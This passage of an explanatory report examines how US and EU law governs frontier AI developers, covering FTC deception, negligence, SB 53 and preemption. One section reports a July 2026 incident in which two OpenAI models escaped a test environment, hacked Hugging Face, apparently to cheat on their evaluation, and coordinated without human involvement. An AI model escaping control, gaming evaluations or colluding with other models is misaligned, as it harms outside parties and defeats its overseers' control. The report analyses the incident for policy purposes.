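The government could also block training or releases. A company that observed the waiting period alone would give its rivals an advantage of up to three months, which shows why Amodei wants a law. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. Without such a law, Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

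Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many firms that make small custom models cannot. The figures support part of his argument, since a cost of $30 million is 0.15% of turnover for the $20 billion developer in the earlier example, but 60% for a start-up with a turnover of $50 million.

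A law could exempt small firms, though VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. A company's support for regulation is weak evidence of capture because, as in the game above, developers may gain from a shared rule that stops a race harming them all. The details of a company's proposal are better evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's framework was far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk. Anthropic, by contrast, would leave state AI rules in place unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal, according to Quartz.

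Voluntary measures don't prevent regulatory capture either, since the companies that signed the accord apparently write their own minimum standards. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability, under which injured people can sue, instead of a system of approvals. Liability penalizes a company only after the harm has happened. It suits common injuries better than catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A court would also have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and it could consult sources such as NIST's draft.

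## How voluntary guidance gains force through other laws

Guidance or a promise that creates no legal duty can still matter in an American court. Regulators can treat a broken public promise as deception. In a negligence case, a judge or jury can use published guidance to help decide what a careful company would have done. A customer can write the guidance into a contract, and a legislature can give legal protection to companies that follow it.

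A hypothetical case shows how these routes differ. A developer's safety framework states that "an independent team will red-team every major model before release". Because a rival is about to launch, the developer releases its next model after testing by its own staff alone, which saves $600,000 and five weeks. Three months later, a gang gets past the model's safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital loses $4 million, and a patient whose ambulance is diverted suffers lasting injuries.

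### Breaking a promise as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show three things, which the FTC set out in a policy statement in the 1980s:

1. The company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
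3. The point was "material", which the FTC explains as important to a consumer's decision to buy or use the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was injured (Fair, 2019), so it could act against the hypothetical developer the day after the launch, before any gang had used the model. The developer broke a specific promise, and the policy statement lists "failure to perform promised services" among deceptive practices. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material. The developer would probably dispute this on the grounds that hardly anyone reads a safety framework, but a hospital choosing between two models might well have read it.

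The FTC would first have to learn, perhaps from an employee, that no outsiders had tested the model. It could then seek an order forbidding the company to mislead people again. The Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC's power to seek injunctions doesn't let it recover consumers' money. Large penalties usually come only if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for example, accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and many can seek a penalty for the first breach.

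Regulators have used these laws against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the FTC, cites the agency's cases against companies including DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and Evolv, which sells weapons scanners. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records, over its claims about how rarely the software made things up. But neither the FTC nor a state seems to have brought a case against a foundation model developer for skipping a safety test it had promised.

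The FTC's latest proposal on AI instead targets companies that steer a model's answers towards undisclosed aims, such as an ideology, and would use section 5 against them (Arnold & Porter, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers tell their users and concluded that the FTC might have no viable case under the proposal, because deception normally requires a material statement, omission or promise.

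Careful wording can protect a developer that skips outside red-teaming in the same way.

| What the developer publishes | How easily the FTC could prove deception |
|---|---|
| "An independent team will red-team every major model before release" | Fairly easily, because the statement is specific and false |
| "We aim to involve outside experts where appropriate" | With difficulty, because the developer can say that it aimed to, or that outsiders weren't appropriate |
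| "We take safety seriously" | Hardly at all, because no fact would disprove it |
| "Our red team found no way past the safeguards", with no mention of an earlier round that found six | Possibly, because a true statement can mislead by what it leaves out |
| Nothing | Hardly at all, unless the silence makes something else misleading |

A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to remove the details that would make a promise useful. Similarly, a developer that closely follows NIST's advice on transparency reports will publish more statements that could turn out to be false than a developer that ignores the advice.

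### Negligence and the standard of care

People who suffer harm can sue the developer for negligence. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. If they succeed, the developer pays damages.

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

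B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. In the invented case, B is $600,000. If outside red-teaming would have cut the chance of a $20 million disaster by five percentage points, it was worth $1 million, more than it cost, and skipping it was careless. With a cut of only two points, it was worth $400,000, and skipping it was reasonable.

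Courts rarely have such figures, so they also consider what other companies do and what experts recommend. The hospital's patient could use NIST's draft to show that developers knew about this kind of misuse and had a practical way to test for it.

Failing to follow NIST's advice would be evidence of carelessness but would not prove it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Tugs did not generally carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court can likewise find that a company was careless although it followed the usual advice, or careful although it did not. In many states, breaking a safety law can by itself establish carelessness if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident. NIST's advice can't have this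 effect because it isn't law.

The draft would also be weak evidence for the patient, because it is voluntary and unfinished. Under the 2025 text, the developer could say that it considered independence and chose to use its own staff. The firmer advice on independence in the 2024 text would have helped the patient more. The developer's own promise may be better evidence than either, since it suggests the company thought outside testing was a sensible precaution.

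The patient would then have to prove causation by showing that an outside team would, more likely than not, have found the flaw in time for the developer to fix it. If the team had only a 40% chance of finding it, the claim would usually fail even if skipping the test was careless. The developer would also blame the gang. Courts are less receptive to this argument when the crime was foreseeable. NIST advises developers to write threat profiles, and one describing such a gang would be strong evidence of foreseeability. Many courts would also reject the hospital's claim, because they don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

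No American court seems to have used AI guidance to set the standard of care in 2025 or 2026, but courts have begun to hear negligence claims against companies that train models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia's negligence claim against Character Technologies to proceed. Her son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, had died by suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care would have required. The parents of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and alleged that it had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI denies responsibility. A trial on such an allegation would give both sides a reason to cite published guidance on testing.

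### Contracts with the government and other customers

A customer can use a contract to make a developer test its model. A hospital, for example, could insist on a term requiring an outside red team's report before each new version. If the developer released a version without the report, the hospital would have to prove only that the developer broke the contract, not that it was careless. The hospital could then refuse to pay, end the contract or claim its losses. But most customers accept a developer's standard terms, which usually limit the developer's liability, and an injured patient has no contract with the developer.

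The federal government has more bargaining power, which it has used mainly to demand documents. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add new terms to their policies for buying language models. The memo mainly concerns political bias, but it also tells agencies to request a model, system or data card covering known risks, measures against them and benchmark scores, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. A company can choose whether to publish a system card, but if it wants to sell a model to an agency, it should expect the agency to ask for one. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy's *AL 2026-05 Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) has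 made the memo's requirements mandatory in the department's purchasing.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has gone further. Its new clause for language models took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual purchasing regulations that it can apply at once while it prepares a formal rule. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe the main terms:

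- The government may run automated tests of the model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may suspend its use at any time.
- The contractor must report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails.
- It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the model is limited to 25% of the order.
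- The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

On an order worth $40 million, that limit would be $10 million, many times what the hypothetical developer saved by skipping the outside test. But the clause does not appear to require red-teaming before a sale, so the developer could skip the test without violating the clause. The clause also covers only models that the government buys and that process government data.

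The developer would be in much more trouble if it falsely told an agency that outsiders had tested the model. Under the False Claims Act, a company that lies about something material to get paid may owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. An employee who knows about the lie can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

GSA's clause was less than seven weeks old in early December 2026, and no agency seems to have publicly enforced it against a foundation model developer.

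### State laws that refer to NIST

Colorado and Texas both passed laws that rewarded companies for following NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or related guidance, but only the Texas law still does.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given a defence to companies that found a violation, for example by red-teaming, fixed it, and otherwise followed NIST's framework or a similar one. It never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), and GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, lists the NIST safe harbour among the provisions the replacement dropped. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

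The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), doesn't mention NIST. It applies to technology that materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers must tell firms that use it about its known limitations and harmful uses. A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets or sets it up for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them, so many foundation models will probably be exempt. Complying with the law is expressly no defence under any other law.

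The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (Texas Legislature, 2025), effective from 1 January 2026, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. It also protects one that discovers a violation through internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, and companies first have 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties are up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

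Under the statute's wording, a company that substantially complies with NIST's framework is protected only if it also found the violation through its own review. Some summaries make this protection sound broader. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, for example, states that a company is not liable if it substantially complies with the framework. The statute names the Generative AI Profile but not the draft on misuse risk, so a developer that followed only the draft would have to argue that the draft was also a recognised framework.

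The protection matters little to most developers because the law prohibits very little that they would do. Most of the prohibitions that apply to private companies require intent, such as building a system to encourage suicide or crime, and a company would know its own intent without red-teaming. The law doesn't require anyone to test a model, and a developer isn't liable when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way. The hypothetical developer therefore wouldn't be liable under this law for the gang's attack. No court seems to have applied the NIST defence to a foundation model developer.

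Other laws give voluntary documents more weight. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

### If the developer had promised nothing

The hypothetical developer got into trouble partly because it made a clear promise. Suppose it had published no framework and still skipped outside red-teaming.

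| Route | With the broken promise | With no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The FTC or a state could act as soon as it learned of the breach | No case, unless another statement was misleading |
| Negligence | The patient could sue after the attack and use the promise as evidence | The patient could still sue, with weaker evidence |
| Contract | A customer could act if its contract included the promise | A customer could act only if it had negotiated its own testing term |
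| Texas law | No liability for the gang's misuse | The same |

A developer that makes no promises faces little risk under deception law, and a negligence claim can succeed only after someone has suffered harm. The risk of such a claim may persuade a cautious company to test before release, but it doesn't require an unwilling one to. A large customer can make testing a condition of the sale, but this works only if the developer wants the contract.

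## State laws that make disclosure compulsory

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to make public promises about safety. Without such promises, a regulator has very little to hold a developer to. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have used it as a model for their own laws.

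The California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as "an industry best practice", but that some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, archived by AGORA). SB 53 therefore makes part of that practice mandatory.

### Who has to comply

Under SB 53, a foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, the threshold the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. For example, if a developer used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the first training run and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the Act applies.

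Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties fall only on large developers. A start-up whose revenue jumped from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not take on those duties until January 2028.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

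- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

NIST's draft on misuse covers much more than SB 53. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down a hospital's network and caused $4 million in losses, SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the attack, because the loss is too small and because people directed it. A developer could leave ordinary criminal hacking out of its plans and still comply with the law.

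### A safety framework that the company must follow

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including:

- how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
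- its safeguards, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it protects unreleased model weights
- how it responds to serious incidents
- how it manages risks from its own internal use of a model, such as a model getting around oversight.

SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, and another rules out only models that could design such a weapon unaided. Both comply with the Act. If each then released a model that could help novices, California could penalise the first company but not the second. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, as they do under deception law. However, the frameworks are public, so critics can compare a weak one with a rival's.

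Lawmakers chose this approach knowingly. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that considered the bill, said companies would be "defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The version her committee approved 9–0 in July 2025 would also have required third-party audits, but the final Act requires a company only to describe how it uses third parties.

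An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "light-touch approach". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that companies can fill in the law's requirements as they establish best practices. This flexibility is useful while testing methods are immature. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cited a report that Governor Newsom had commissioned, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". The report gave the example of tobacco companies, which had distorted public understanding of smoking even though evidence was available.

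A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer could drop a promise from its framework on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and tell the public on 31 March. However, a court could well hold it to the version on its website when the model was released.

### Reports when a model is released

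Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report need only give the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing this information meets this requirement.

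Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after launching the model, in a release it called experimental. SB 53's deadline rules out such a delay. The law has an exception for giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that would be hard to apply to a free product that anyone could use. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Whether that reason held would now depend on the amount of computing used to train the model, and not on whether the company had a better one.

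The content requirements are less strict than the deadline. A company can comply with a "summary" that omits the red team's size, skills, hours and level of access, which readers need to interpret the result. It may also redact trade secrets, although under NIST's disclosure advice trade secrecy is not an accepted reason for withholding test results. If it redacts anything, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

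### Reports that only the state sees

Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. The public can't obtain these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law.

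All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals. These may show how common such incidents are, but they will not help customers choose between developers.

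### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

Unlike the Federal Trade Commission in a deception case, the state doesn't have to show that the statement mattered to a consumer's decision to buy. A developer that promised in its framework to have an independent team red-team every major model before release, and then used only its own staff, could face a penalty for breaking the framework even if no customer had read it.

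Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. If that developer saved $600,000 by skipping the outside team, the expected loss from a single maximum penalty would exceed the saving only if the chance of having to pay were above 60%. Penalties for several violations could add up.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. The attorney general might try to use California's general law on unfair business practices instead.

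### Protection for whistleblowers

An outside regulator may never discover that a company has broken its framework unless an employee reports it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem, but not reports to journalists.

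If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

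An engineer who maintains a company's servers and notices a model probing other firms' networks is probably not a covered employee under SB 53. California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves, still protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. But SB 53 sets no safety standard, so a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law, and the engineer may then have no protection under either statute.

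### How much of the voluntary advice is now compulsory

| Voluntary recommendation or pledge | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul commitments) | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Evaluate and red-team models before release (NIST) | No general duty to test; large developers must describe their approach and summarise their assessments |
| Use independent experts (White House pledge) | Large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
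| Publish transparency reports (NIST) | Compulsory by the day of release |
| Secure model weights (White House pledge, NIST) | Large developers must describe their practices and follow them |
| Share threat profiles and methods with other companies (NIST) | Nothing |
| Report misuse to databases and other developers (NIST) | Only critical safety incidents, and only to the authorities |
| Promise not to sue good-faith researchers (NIST) | Nothing |

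SB 53 can also give voluntary federal guidance legal force more directly. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" whose standards for incident reporting are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, after which failing to meet the document's standards violates SB 53.

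California's attorney general could therefore penalise a company for departing from a NIST text that NIST itself has no power to enforce. NIST's current draft would probably not qualify, because its advice on reporting misuse has no deadline. A developer could also choose to follow California's own rules instead.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have set a safety standard, though a vague one, by banning developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban, cut the penalties and brought the text close to SB 53.

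| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more than $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | The same |
| Published safety framework | Required, and binding on the company | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
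| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Companies that operate in both New York and California may end up reporting incidents to both states by New York's shorter deadline. A developer that identified a reportable incident on 1 March 2027 would have to tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. Once it had told New York, it would have little reason to wait before telling California.

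Illinois has enacted a third law. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws of all three states deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when an incident tested its definitions. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was evaluating internally got out of a secure test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models exploited a security flaw and were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI staff later said the models had coordinated through message boards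 without human involvement.

State officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Act recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face incident qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury | No: the models broke into another company, and nobody has reported an injury |
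| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Apparently not: no reported harm comes near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but without a reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last kind has an exception for tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI could not easily rely on that exception if the evaluation was meant to measure something else. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously "deceptive", and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the escape showed a greater risk of mass casualties. Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a story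 by the news service CalMatters. That reading seems fairer than a flat statement that SB 53 did not apply.

SB 53's framework requirements could apply as well as its incident definition. A framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI committed in its framework to particular controls on internal testing and did not apply them, it could owe a penalty whether or not the escape was reportable.

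OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The proposal covers only incidents involving a model capable of both bypassing another party's security and compromising that party's confidential information, so a model that merely escaped onto the internet might not count. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change might hold back competitors with less money for security.

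Some critics blame Newsom's 2024 veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits from January 2026. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the bill would have let California start requiring audits and steps to prevent a loss of control. An audit requirement only six months old might not have caught the problem, but it would have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to examine its test environment.

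### What a subpoena can obtain

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office is also monitoring whether the wider industry complies with California law.

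SB 53 is only one possible basis for a case. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists state consumer protection, data security and privacy laws among those Bonta is watching. OpenAI also signed a binding agreement with Bonta when it restructured in 2025. Its security commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If OpenAI broke that agreement, California might have a stronger claim than under SB 53.

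California's attorney general could subpoena logs of the models' activity, internal warnings and records of who approved the test. A company that refuses a subpoena risks a court order and then punishment for contempt, though it can ask the court to narrow the demand. CAISI, by contrast, could not make OpenAI hand over its staff's emails about the test environment.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI for records on what the document calls the "July 2026 Intrusion". The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena contained 16 requests and relied entirely on a state law against deceptive trade practices. One request was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Those names could lead investigators to the best witnesses, but employees may be slower to raise concerns if doing so could put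 them in a state's files.

Fifteen states have separately demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. CAISI has one advantage over these states because it can test a model before release, whereas an investigation usually begins after something has gone wrong.

By early December 2026, California did not seem to have penalized OpenAI or anyone else under SB 53. This is weak evidence about whether companies are complying, because the Act was less than a year old, investigations are slow, and many breaches would be invisible from outside.

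### Checking what companies claim

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It presents the Act as a way to gather evidence. Because companies know most about their models, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the results, and government bodies then verify the claims. Lawmakers can use this evidence to write better rules later.

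SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to inspect a developer, test a model or demand the data behind a summary, so it may not be able to tell how much testing a summary is based on.

The Carnegie report concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents. It lists several decisions officials still have to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also warns that the state will have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

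California enacted two laws on outside checks of AI in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the verification organisations "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system goes beyond minimum legal requirements. Connecticut and Virginia already had comparable laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

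These laws help establish which organisations can check a developer, but frontier developers do not yet have to let those organisations into their laboratories. In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Newsom asked experts to consider requiring this access (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). He also asked them to consider independent verification of the documents that companies file, an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models, and a definition of critical safety incidents that includes cases like Hugging Face.

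At an October hearing on SB 53, legislators promised a comprehensive set of bills. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) adds that Anthropic had written to Newsom that month to say courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

Bauer-Kahan introduced the first of these bills, AB 1, in December. It would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to report losses of control, and let a state agency shut down a model in an emergency. The shutdown power would be the largest change because it would let the state act on a danger that no company had promised to avoid. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill can begin to move through the legislature in January 2027.

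### The federal effort to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Under the order, the Federal Communications Commission would also consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

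An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Under the Constitution, state law gives way to valid federal law, which in practice means an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it, but Congress has so far passed no statute on the subject.

To preempt state AI laws, the FCC would have to find authority in statutes on communications such as telephone, radio and cable. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide whether those statutes cover safety reports on AI models without deferring to the FCC, and it seems doubtful that they do. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general wrote to the FCC that month to oppose any such attempt, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

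The Justice Department could also argue that a state law violates the Constitution directly, for example because California is regulating business in other states. The Supreme Court took a narrow view of that objection in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them.

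A free-speech argument may be stronger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. A developer could claim that SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions about disputed risks. California could answer that a company's test results and safety procedures are facts about its own product. No court seems to have ruled on this, and xAI's pending challenge to Colorado's AI statute on automated decisions raises different questions.

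Congress could settle the matter but has been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress does not seem to have passed any override since, though an early draft of the Great American AI Act included one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

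Supporters of a federal override argue that companies shouldn't have to follow up to 50 different sets of rules. That concern is reasonable, but it is less pressing for frontier developers than for firms covered by other kinds of AI law, because the three existing laws are similar. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's rules or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling". If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers would no longer have any general legal duty to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident.

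## Binding duties in the European Union

An American developer that sells its models in Europe would still have some legal duties even if Congress overrode every state law. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market (a "provider"), wherever it is headquartered. According to The Next Web, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

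### What every provider must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties. Every provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and hand it to the authorities on request
- give firms that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
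- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers of free, open-source models with published weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The amount of documentation required depends on a model's size and risk, according to *Annex XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Of these documents, only the training summary has to be public. The technical documentation goes to the authorities, chiefly the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but not of their training data. The public can therefore learn more about how a model did in safety tests from disclosures under SB 53 than from those under Article 53.

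### Additional duties for the most capable models

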